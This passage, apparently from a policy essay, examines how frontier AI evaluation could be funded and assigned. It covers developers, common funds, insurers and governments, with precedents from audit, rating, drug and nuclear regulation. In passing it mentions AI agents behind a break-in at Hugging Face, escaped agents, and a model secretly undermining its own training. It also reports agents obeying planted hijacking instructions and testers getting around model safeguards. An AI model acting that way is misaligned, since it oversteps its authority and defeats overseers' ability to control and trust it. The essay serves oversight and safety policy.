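- **Access:** what the evaluator could see and what the developer put off limits. For example, METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in under terms that excluded how the agents' behaviour had arisen during training, as MINT Lab reports.
- **Withheld findings:** how many there were, the reason for each, and whether the evaluator thought they affected the conclusions.
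- **Refusals:** evaluators that declined to certify the model or left before finishing. This would expose a developer that had tried four IVOs before finding a fifth that said yes.
- **Incidents:** what happened, when, and which evaluators had examined the model beforehand.

Illinois will collect some of this information but won't publish most of it. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Those reports are exempt from freedom of information requests, and the state's annual summaries, which begin by January 2029, will be anonymized.

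Some secrecy is justified. If test questions became public, a developer could train a model to answer them, and the model would look safer than it was. A log should also leave out instructions for making weapons, unfixed security holes and the names of employees who spoke in confidence. Developers can reasonably protect their training methods too, though they may use that reason to hide embarrassing facts.

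AVERI and Google announced a test in August 2026 that kept each side's material private from the other. AVERI wanted to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, without showing Google its questions, and Google didn't want to hand over the model. After both sides approved the code, the encrypted questions and model went into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't read. Only AVERI could decrypt the answers, which it then graded. The encryption added less than 5% to the computing needed, and most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review.

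The method still required some trust in Google. AVERI couldn't inspect all the code, and Google's own services verified that the enclave was genuine. The public also learned nothing about the model's safety, because AVERI gave its results only to Google. A log entry could at least have recorded that a confidential report existed.

The log could also reveal later changes to such a report. The evaluator would publish a hash of the report there, like those in certificate logs. A court or regulator that obtained the report years later could recalculate the hash and check that it matched. The evaluator would need to add a long random number to the report before hashing it. Otherwise, if the only secret in the report were a score from 0 to 100, anyone could hash all 101 possibilities and find the match, much as Helme found eMudhra's keys.

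Developers would have little reason to fill in such a log honestly unless somebody required it, as browsers do with CAs. A state could refuse to count audits that weren't logged, or large customers could refuse to rely on them when buying. People would also have to read the entries. Fina's first unauthorised certificates went unnoticed in public logs for about a year and a half, so whoever funds AI evaluation may need to pay for people to read the log as well as for evaluators.

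## Would a common fund or insurers be better paymasters than AI developers?

A common fund or an insurer might have less reason than a developer to reward a lenient report, but much depends on who supplies the money, who chooses the evaluator and who sets the fee. Supporters of a common fund often treat these three decisions as one.

### What pooling changes

In the payment model, an evaluator's temptation to soften a report depends on how much future work a harsh one would put at risk, not on where the money comes from. If six developers paid into a fund but each still chose its own evaluator, a harsh report would put as much work at risk as before.

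Moving the choice of evaluator to a neutral body has a much larger effect, provided that body ignores whether the last report was harsh. But a fund would be a bigger customer than any single developer, because it would control work at all of them. Suppose the fund's future work is worth $12 million to the evaluator in the payment model's invented case. If the fund's managers dislike trouble, and a harsh report lowers the evaluator's chance of getting that work by only ten percentage points, then reporting honestly would cost the evaluator an expected $1.2 million.

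| Invented case | Expected cost of honesty | Expected cost of shading | Cheaper course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund pays, developer still chooses | $0.9m | $0.5m | Shading |
| Fund pays and chooses, ignoring past findings | $0 | $0.5m | Honesty |
| Fund pays and chooses, but slightly prefers mild reports | $1.2m | $0.5m | Shading |

The fee mostly affects how much work an evaluator can afford to do, which is why the pool in Gujarat paid more than plants had. A higher fee can backfire if the developer still chooses the evaluator, because the evaluator then has more to lose if the developer goes elsewhere.

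None of these decisions makes it likelier that someone will catch a shaded report. A fund would have to pay for back-checks as well.

### Three proposals

The Federation of American Scientists published the most official version in September 2026. Under its plan, a federal clearinghouse would:

1. accredit AI auditing firms against minimum standards, with direct government oversight of the firms;
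2. collect fees from developers that opt in;
3. use the money to sustain the market for audits, including firms new to it;
4. assign an accredited auditor to each audit.

This moves the choice of auditor away from the developer, but leaves the developer to decide whether to take part.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a private fund instead. The Frontier Model Forum would bring together the first members and provide the initial money, perhaps by expanding its AI Safety Fund. Each company would then contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, and philanthropists could add more. An independent non-profit would run the fund, decide who qualified as an assessor, choose and pay the assessors, and move them to a different company after a set period. Koivula and Tlaie think independent management would ease antitrust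 concerns about competitors pooling their money.

Brundage and colleagues list several other payers in an appendix to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Insurers could pay, or regulators could administer a pool. Money could also come from businesses that use AI in high-stakes or regulated work, or from an industry-wide levy run by an industry body or an independent one. The appendix doesn't specify who would choose the auditor. It singles out insurers and regulators but recommends no model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. That caution is reasonable, although the Gujarat experiment gives fairly good evidence about combining assigning auditors with back-checking their work.

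The proposals treat evaluators' skills differently. Accreditation by the clearinghouse would set a minimum standard for every auditor, while Koivula and Tlaie would ask for strong internal security and a record of attacking models to find weaknesses. Brundage and colleagues would add endorsements for particular specialities, which a fund could use to match evaluators to tasks.

Access is harder to arrange because the developer controls it no matter who pays. Koivula and Tlaie suggest encrypted analysis and secure test environments. They also want a protected channel for assessors to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate. But a voluntary fund could do little more than publicise the offence or expel the company, and a company that didn't want to be assessed might welcome expulsion.

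### What a small levy would buy

Koivula and Tlaie calculated in mid-2025 that their 0.05% of capital spending would come to between $10 million and $50 million a year for each leading company, based on spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. They compare this to what large American companies pay for financial audits.

With six contributing companies, the fund would collect $60 million a year if all paid the lower amount and $300 million if all paid the higher one. The UK AI Security Institute, with more than 100 technical staff, has £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues.

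Skilled inspection costs roughly $443,000 per person per year, including overheads, judging by the 2026 budget of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American body that inspects company auditors. That budget is $362.1 million for about 817 staff. At the same rate, a team of six working for four months, like Apollo Research's at OpenAI, would cost about $890,000.

| Each company pays | Fund's yearly income | Staff it could support | Four-month projects by teams of six |
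|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | $60m | About 135 | About 67 |
| $50m | $300m | About 675 | About 338 |

AI specialists may cost much more than accountants, but even at twice the price, the smaller fund could pay for 33 such projects a year, or five for each company with a few left over for back-checks. The money would go further if developers gave evaluators free use of their models. The EU's Code of Practice expects them to do so, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

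The larger fund would have trouble spending its money. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on third-party safety assessment of frontier AI, including 21 to 50 at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo. To employ 675 people, the fund would have to train most of them or hire them from developers.

Capital spending is also an awkward basis for a levy. A developer that rents its computing power from a cloud provider would owe less than one that builds its own data centres, even if the two trained equally dangerous models. A levy on revenue would avoid this. At a rate of 0.1%, the smallest developer that Illinois's audit law covers, with revenue just above $500 million, would pay about $500,000. That wouldn't cover one four-month project, so larger developers would have to subsidise its evaluation.

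### How the levy for audit regulation has worked

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The board registers audit firms, sets their standards, inspects their work and punishes misconduct. Listed companies and brokers must pay for it through an annual fee. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors, so the fee is a precedent for funding checks on auditors' work, but not for paying auditors from a common fund.

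The levy was set to bring in $306 million for 2026, including $280.3 million from listed companies, according to Ho (2026), in *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*. A company that dislikes an inspection of its auditor can't withhold its share.

However, government officials can reduce the total. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, must approve both the budget and the fee. According to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*, SEC chairman Paul Atkins said that the fee "functions as a tax" and called the SEC's oversight a crucial check on the board. The board cut its 2026 budget by 9.4% under pressure from the SEC, and planned to cut 47 of its 864 positions, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*. Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy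 and $350m budget for 2027*, reports a further cut that would leave the budget about 12% below its 2025 level.

Automatic cuts to federal spending apply even to the board, though its money comes from companies. According to the SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026), the board had to hold back $20.6 million in 2026 because of these cuts. The amount held back in 2025 became available again a year later, so the rule mostly delays spending.

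The board's approach has changed too. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that it proposed dropping a rule that would have made the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls. In August, Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* that the board also planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate. Neither step proves that inspections have become laxer, and Thomson Reuters judged the budget cut modest. But a steady levy doesn't determine how strict a regulator will be.

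Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The government would have the final say on its standards. A compulsory levy would protect such a body from AI developers, but it would do less to protect it from a government that wanted developers to face less scrutiny.

### Why the SEC never assigned rating agencies

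The closest American precedent for assigning assessors is a plan that Congress wrote into law but the SEC never carried out. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into complex bonds, then picked and paid the agencies that rated them. Many top-rated bonds failed. In 2010 Senator Al Franken proposed that a board under the SEC randomly choose the agency to give each new bond its first rating. HousingWire's *Dodd bill amendment will assign credit rating agencies deals* quotes him as saying that the conflict of interest had cost American investors and pensioners "billions and billions of dollars".

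Some doubted the board from the start. The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, pointed out that rating agencies and investment firms would hold a majority of its seats.

The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, required the SEC to study the idea first. The SEC then had to set up an assignment system unless it found that an alternative would serve investors better, as Chapman and Cutler's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)* explains. But the law required a rule only as the SEC "determines is necessary or appropriate", which left the agency considerable discretion.

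The SEC's staff collected 32 comment letters, six of them from rating agencies, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. They reported in December 2012, about five months after the law's deadline. The staff made no definitive recommendations, as the Center for Financial Stability's *SEC Issues Special Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* noted, and asked for more research instead. Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) reported that some investors and rating services supported assignment, but most firms in the market opposed it.

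The following May, the SEC held a public meeting with separate panels on assigning agencies, encouraging ratings that no issuer had requested, and other ways to pay agencies, according to its *Credit Ratings Roundtable*. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, argued in *The SEC's Credit Ratings Roundtable* that every model has its own conflicts of interest and market distortions, so the task is to manage them. That is true, but some conflicts do much more damage than others, and the argument gives no reason to prefer the existing model.

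Industry opposition probably mattered most, along with the SEC's legal freedom to keep looking for something better. The alternatives were also underdeveloped. The GAO, Congress's audit office, found seven other ways to pay rating agencies, none of them in use and some with few details (GAO 2012). Several of their designers saw little point in continuing, because regulators seemed uninterested and the SEC, which was waiting for better research, had not contacted them.

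Nobody therefore knows whether random assignment would have improved ratings. The episode suggests that an AI law should set a date for assignment to begin and let the regulator adjust the details afterwards. If the regulator may compare every alternative first, opponents can prevent assignment by prolonging the comparison.

### Objections to a common fund

Developers could gain control of a fund they pay for. Under Koivula and Tlaie's formula, if one company owed $50 million and five others owed $10 million each, the first would supply half the money. Even without a seat on the board, it could worry the managers, who might have to dismiss half their staff if it left. The risk would be smaller if companies committed their money several years in advance and couldn't attach conditions to it. A compulsory levy would protect the fund even more, but would expose it to political pressure like that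 on the PCAOB.

A neutral body may also choose badly. If a fund lists ten evaluators and only two understand biological weapons, a random draw for a biosecurity audit will pick an unqualified one 80% of the time. Apollo specialises in deceptive behaviour by models and SecureBio in biological risks, so a fund should draw only from evaluators qualified for the task. A draw would work even with two qualified evaluators, since neither could improve its chances by pleasing the developer. If no single evaluator had all the necessary skills, several could work together, as Brundage and colleagues suggest.

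Another drawback of purely random assignment is that a brilliant evaluator gets no more work than a barely competent one. A fund could pay bonuses for accuracy, as the Gujarat researchers did, but only where a second team can repeat the tests.

Because the clearinghouse's fees are optional, developers can free ride. A developer that stays out saves its fee but still benefits if other companies' audits make the public less afraid of AI. Suppose a fund needs $60 million and six developers pay $10 million each. If two leave, the other four must pay $15 million each, which gives them more reason to leave too. The developers with the most to hide are also the least likely to join. The levy would have to be compulsory unless membership brought them something they wanted, such as the right to bid for public contracts. Brundage and colleagues do want governments to build audit requirements into their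 purchasing.

Delay is the best-supported objection to a common fund, given what happened to Franken's plan. It is also Anthropic's reason for paying Accenture directly in the meantime. But a developer can give up the choice of evaluator without waiting for a common fund. It could give its existing evaluation budget to an outside non-profit that picks the evaluators and sets their fees. This would require no new law or agreement with rivals. It would be weaker than a compulsory fund because the developer could end the arrangement, but while it lasted, the developer could not replace an evaluator with a milder one. Defenders of direct payment as a temporary measure should explain why the developer also needs to choose the evaluator.

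### Why insurers might want accurate tests

Gabriel Weil, a law professor and a fellow at the Institute for Law and AI, argues in AI Frontiers that the best judge of a risk is someone who pays if the judgement is wrong. His main example is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau. It was backed by fire insurers, who needed to know how dangerous electrical equipment was. If the bureau passed a faulty product and a building burned down, the insurers lost money.

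Manufacturers now pay for UL's tests themselves, which looks like the arrangement Weil criticises. He replies that buyers of a toaster or lamp are usually the people it might injure, so they want a mark they can trust. Customers have less reason to demand strict tests of frontier AI, since much of the danger is to other people. He prefers the example of American car insurers, who pay claims to people their customers injure and fund an institute that rates cars partly on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians.

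Weil would therefore require AI developers to carry liability insurance. The government would set the minimum cover and make sure insurers could pay. Before selling a policy, an insurer would assess the developer, either with its own specialists or by hiring an independent evaluator. It would charge more for greater risks and could make cover conditional on safety improvements. Policies would last a year, and a major change, such as a new frontier training run, would trigger another assessment.

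An evaluator hired by an insurer has little to gain by slanting its report, because the insurer would lose money by relying on it. Brundage and colleagues likewise call insurers "natural principals for auditing services", although two contributors to their paper work for the AI Underwriting Company, which insures AI systems. But the developer would still choose its insurer, and might prefer one that hired undemanding evaluators. Weil's case depends on potential claims being large and frequent enough that hiring such evaluators would lose the insurer money.

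### When an insurer has too little to lose

For ordinary accidents, claims probably would have that effect. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance each year of causing $200 million of damage, all of it insured. The insurer expects to pay $20 million a year. If a $2 million evaluation leads to repairs that halve the chance, the insurer's expected claims fall by $10 million a year, so the evaluation is well worth buying.

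Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, and the insurer has only $5 billion to lose before it fails. Society's expected loss is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's is $5 million. An evaluation that cost $10 million and halved the risk would save society $500 million a year on average and save the insurer $2.5 million, so the insurer wouldn't buy it.

Weil accepts this. He argues that for the most extreme risks an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor, and notes that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, far more than private insurers could cover. He would have the government monitor those risks directly, require insurers to disclose their assessments, and hold them accountable for false ones. Disclosure matters for smaller risks too, because an insurer that paid for an accurate test would otherwise have good reason to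 hide the results from competitors, which would also keep them from the public.

He also argues that better security, containment and monitoring would both reduce everyday claims and make a catastrophe less likely. All three are relevant to the failures behind the break-in at Hugging Face. The argument is convincing for theft and escaped agents, but less so for a model that quietly undermines its own training, which might produce no claims until it did something terrible.

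A shortage of past claims is less of a problem than it seems. Insurers covered satellite launches before any insured launch had failed, and they formed pools to cover nuclear reactors after the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, although no insured reactor had melted down. Weil expects insurers to charge more where evidence is limited, which would give developers a reason to be more open. But an insurer can also charge a high premium instead of investigating. A developer that wants a discount may then commission its own favourable evidence, and the insurer would need enough expertise to judge whether that evidence is reliable.

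Competition can reward insurers for optimism too. If several bid for the same developer, the one that most underestimates the danger can offer the lowest price. An insurer that ignored a disaster with a 2% chance each year would have an 82% chance of going ten years without a claim, and could win many customers from more careful rivals in that time. Weil warns that bearing risk doesn't by itself make insurers careful. He wants them to hold enough capital for the losses they cover, and developers to bear part of every loss.

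The comparison with UL is weakest on liability. A fire insurer normally pays when a building burns, even if nobody was at fault, but a liability insurer pays only what its customer legally owes. If an AI system helps a criminal but the victims can't prove it or have no legal claim against the developer, the insurer loses nothing and has no financial reason to test for that danger. Laws that shield developers from lawsuits, like the one California considered, would also make insurers less careful.

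### AI insurance in 2026

Insurers already sell cover for narrower AI risks, where losses happen often enough for insurers to learn from them and are small enough for insurers to pay. According to AI Frontiers, Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and underwriters at Lloyd's of London back policies for losses from chatbots' errors and invented answers. Some cyber insurers cover security failures caused by AI and fraud committed with deepfakes.

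Other insurers want to leave AI risks out of their policies. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests about such exclusions, and to require frontier developers that sell to the state to carry explicit AI cover. Few developers would buy cover for a catastrophe voluntarily, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Weil's plan would therefore need legislation, as a compulsory levy would. He thinks Congress could add it to the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers.

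For losses too large for one insurer, Weil suggests making all frontier developers share liability for any catastrophe one of them causes. American nuclear operators have a similar obligation under the Price-Anderson Act, which lets the government collect money from all of them after an accident at any reactor. The government could also cover part of the loss, as it does for terrorism under a programme capped at $100 billion a year.

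Shared liability could make a common fund stricter. If six developers had to help pay for one another's disasters, five would have a financial reason to want a rigorous audit of the sixth. They might still agree to go easy on one another, and a very large catastrophe could bankrupt all six. Contributors to a fund without shared liability have no such reason to want strict audits, and may share an interest in mild ones.

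## Should governments pay for AI evaluation or do it themselves?

A government can provide AI evaluation in three ways. It can employ evaluators and pay them from taxes, as Britain does. It can hire private evaluators through contracts or grants, as the European AI Office does when it pays METR for advice. Or it can employ evaluators and charge AI developers for their work, as the United States does with nuclear inspectors. All three can stop developers from choosing their evaluators, which would remove the main cause of leniency in the payment model. But evaluators may then feel pressure from ministers, from officials who award contracts, or from an industry whose fees fund their agency.

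### What three governments have built

The UK AI Security Institute has the most money for testing, with £66 million a year. It has no legal power to demand a model, so it needs developers' consent to test unreleased ones. With that consent, its testers found ways around the safeguards of every system they tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), but the work was getting harder. For two models released six months apart, the time an expert needed to find a general method of getting help with biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours.

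The American counterpart gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth as much, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The government recently changed its name from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. At the $443,000 per person that the American audit inspectorate spends, $10 million would support about 23 people.

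The centre can still produce useful results. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to obey malicious instructions planted to hijack them. The centre didn't need DeepSeek's permission because anyone can download its models, but it does need permission to test an unreleased model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

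The centre also works with private companies. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale AI published a test of chemistry risks in October 2026, the first from its partnership with the centre. Meta, which develops AI models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. A government that relies on private evaluators therefore has to check their ties to developers, just as a common fund would.

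The European AI Office has the strongest powers of the three, since it can now demand access to models and fine developers. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, though many did not work on testing frontier models. That year it offered about €9 million for private help assessing risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Its best-known publication is the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted under its supervision. The Code shows that the office can get most of the industry to accept rules, but it is weak evidence of how well the office can test a model.

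### What the White House and Congress propose

The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but hadn't published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that the administration preferred the industry to police itself. One official told her that worried companies had every right and ability to "throttle their models". President Trump asked developers that month for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, but didn't say how his administration would monitor it.

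The White House now demands more of frontier developers. Its Super Intelligence Force has given them until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Developers will presumably choose and pay those auditors. The short deadline also favours auditing firms that can start immediately over those that would need to recruit specialists.

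Congress is considering three bills that would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Hashim and colleagues describe this as effectively the administration's current approach. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three.

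The SAFE AI Act would change evaluators' position the most, because the discussion draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would have the close view that embedded evaluators want, but wouldn't depend on the developer to renew a contract. Two Democrats and a Republican are sponsoring the bill. It would also introduce civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger, according to their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). A team of six at each of six developers would cost about $16 million a year at the audit inspectorate's rate, more than the American centre's whole budget.

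Anthropic has circulated a draft bill of its own. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Evaluators would still want to be hired again, though. The draft drew more criticism for another clause, which would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. Anthropic said it would revise the bill, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

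Many campaigners care more about who sets the standards than about who employs the testers. In September, the campaign group ARI (2026) and its allies asked the Senate to let the government set binding standards and to require independent audits, which private auditors could carry out.

### When other industries use public inspectors

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine audit regimes to see when governments do the checking themselves. Eight are American, including those for airliners, medical devices, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. The ninth is the EU's regime for large online platforms. The paper scores each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on up to seven features, using rough public measures. For example, it uses auditors' salaries to estimate how rare their skills are. It then compares the scores with how much public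 bodies do in designing audits, collecting evidence and judging the results.

Public bodies did more where accidents could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain, compliance was expensive to verify and the evidence was sensitive. They also did more where a few companies dominated the market, perhaps because there are fewer audits to do. Nuclear cybersecurity averaged 2.66 and aviation 2.43. Radio devices scored 1.43. In that industry, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government checks the auditors.

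AI scored between 1.7 and 2.86, depending mostly on how dangerous one thinks it is, so we can't tell from the scores whether it is more like a power grid (1.86) or a nuclear plant. If policymakers accept that the risks may be severe, Stein and colleagues want public bodies to be directly involved in tests that need access to a model's inner workings or reveal sensitive information. They would leave simple benchmarks and audits of governance and security mostly to private firms under public supervision.

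That division makes sense for benchmarks but is less convincing for governance, where an auditor's mistakes are much harder to discover.

The study describes how governments arranged these regimes but did not measure how well they worked. This matters because a formally public regime can still rely heavily on the company it oversees. In aviation, for example, Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX on the government's behalf, and two of the planes later crashed, killing 346 people.

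For staffing, Stein and colleagues counted the public employees who work on audits in each industry and scaled the numbers to the American generative AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024.

| Regime | Public audit staff | Scaled to AI in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |

They conclude that a large jurisdiction may need hundreds of auditors, but call the estimate a rough first attempt. The nuclear figure comes from multiplying 40 people by between 31 and 50, so a small error in the count would greatly change the result. They acknowledge that revenue is also a poor guide to staffing. If AI companies' sales rose tenfold, the government wouldn't need ten times as many inspectors to examine the same six developers.

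A different calculation gives a similar answer. Stein and colleagues assume that testing for a single threat could take up to a dozen people. Covering five threats at six developers at the same time would take up to 360 people. At $443,000 each, that many people would cost about $160 million a year, 16 times what the American centre gets. Stein and colleagues suggest combining taxes with industry fees.

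### Regulators that live on industry fees

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission must by law recover nearly all its budget, apart from some excluded activities, from the companies it regulates. In recent years fees have covered more than four-fifths of a budget above $900 million. Reactor owners pay an annual charge, and applicants pay around $300 for each hour staff spend on their case. If an inspector finds a fault, the company can't stop paying or switch to a more lenient regulator. But hourly charges make a careful review expensive for the applicant, and in 2024 Congress ordered lower rates for developers of advanced reactors.

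Drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review new medicines since 1992. The fee for a full application was more than $4 million in 2025, and fees cover roughly two-thirds of the agency's spending on human drugs. In return, the FDA promises to meet deadlines, such as completing 90% of standard reviews within ten months. It negotiates these deadlines with the industry, and Congress must renew the programme every five years.

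Reviews became much faster. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that earlier access to drugs saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons caused the loss of at most 56,000. But Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues found in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012) that approvals bunched just before the deadlines, and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems afterwards, including withdrawals and severe warnings.

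The two findings are compatible, since rushed decisions can cause harm even when faster reviews help overall. They also suggest that the conditions attached to industry money matter more than the money itself. In exchange for fees, the FDA owes the industry a timetable for reviews, though it owes no company an approval. AI developers would probably ask for a timetable too, because a few months' delay can erase their lead over a rival. A government that charged them fees could set the amount by law and let evaluators take longer when they found something worrying.

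### Paying private regulators unless they miss something

A government that can't recruit hundreds of experts could instead pay private regulators, such as Connecticut's independent verification organisations, in a way that rewards careful work. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to compare two ways of doing this. Under a bounty, a regulator earns money only when it catches an unsafe company. Under a "vigilant incentive", the government always pays the regulator but takes the money back if it discovers the regulator missed a danger it should have caught.

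In the model, each regulator decides whether to invest in good tests. AI companies see its choice and then decide how careful to be. If one unit in the model is worth $1 million, good tests cost the regulator an extra $1 million and the government's payment is $1.2 million. The table shows what a regulator earns if companies behave safely only when the tests are good.

| Payment | Regulator with good tests | Regulator with useless tests |
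|---|---|---|
| Bounty | Loses $1m | $0 |
| Vigilant incentive | Gains $0.2m | $0 |

With a bounty, good tests deter companies from behaving recklessly, so the regulator catches nobody and still has a $1 million bill. It therefore stops investing, and companies become reckless again. With a vigilant incentive, a regulator with good tests keeps its payment even when it finds nothing, while a careless one has to return it.

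Bova and colleagues add that a regulator funded by bounties might exaggerate dangers. Their argument is compatible with paying outsiders like Wayne, who found eMudhra's keys, as long as the regulator's ordinary income doesn't depend on such discoveries.

The weakness of vigilant incentives is that the government has to discover the misses, and the theoretical model assumes that it always does. A careless regulator saves $1 million on tests and risks losing $1.2 million, so careful work pays only if the government discovers more than five misses in six. If it discovers one in ten, the payment must exceed $10 million. Even one in ten may be optimistic for an AI model that secretly undermines its own training.

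The government would therefore still need its own evaluators, as Bova and colleagues accept, though it could use them for back-checks. It could employ fewer of them if it offered private regulators larger payments, because a careless regulator would then lose more each time it was caught.

In the model, a government regulator deterred recklessness more than private regulators that were equally good at detecting danger, but it also slowed companies when society would have gained from their taking risks. Bova and colleagues therefore see an advantage in private regulators, but find that it matters much less when AI could greatly harm outsiders. The comparison assumes that a government regulator always makes the effort to test well, which the recent history of the American centre gives some reason to doubt.

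### Politics, pay, secrecy and national rivalry

In April 2026 the American centre's new director lost the job within days of his appointment. His successor resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent leader since. According to ABC News, two former officials said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. Critics fear the administration could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

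A legal duty to publish and a director whom the president couldn't easily dismiss would help protect the centre's findings in a way that more money wouldn't. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee advanced a bill in June to put the centre into law and authorise its funding. The bill would at least make it harder for an administration to abolish the centre quietly.

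Pay is another obstacle. The standard American civil service scale stops just short of $200,000, and frontier developers can pay several times that. METR's founder has explained that non-profits have the same difficulty, so low government pay is a weak argument for leaving the work to them. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of approved outside experts whom the government can hire quickly. According to Curi, some White House officials already think existing evaluators are too close to the leading companies, but the government would have to recruit from much the same small community.

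One possible reason for governments to test AI models themselves is that officials with security clearances can compare a model's answers with classified knowledge about weapons, which most private evaluators aren't allowed to see. But officials can also hide results that have nothing to do with weapons. The American centre stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August Congress began asking why. A government could keep dangerous details secret and still publish which models it tested and what it concluded.

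National rivalry could also affect what a state evaluator looks for. The American centre's report on DeepSeek may be entirely accurate, but a government that wants its own companies to win has less reason to publicise similar faults in their models. Having several governments test the same model could help. Britain has less at stake than the United States in the success of OpenAI or Anthropic, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But British evaluators can test an unreleased American model only if its developer lets them, and a developer that expected a harsh report could refuse. Congress could prevent this by requiring developers to give approved foreign institutes access, but it may not want to share American companies' most valuable secrets, even with an ally.
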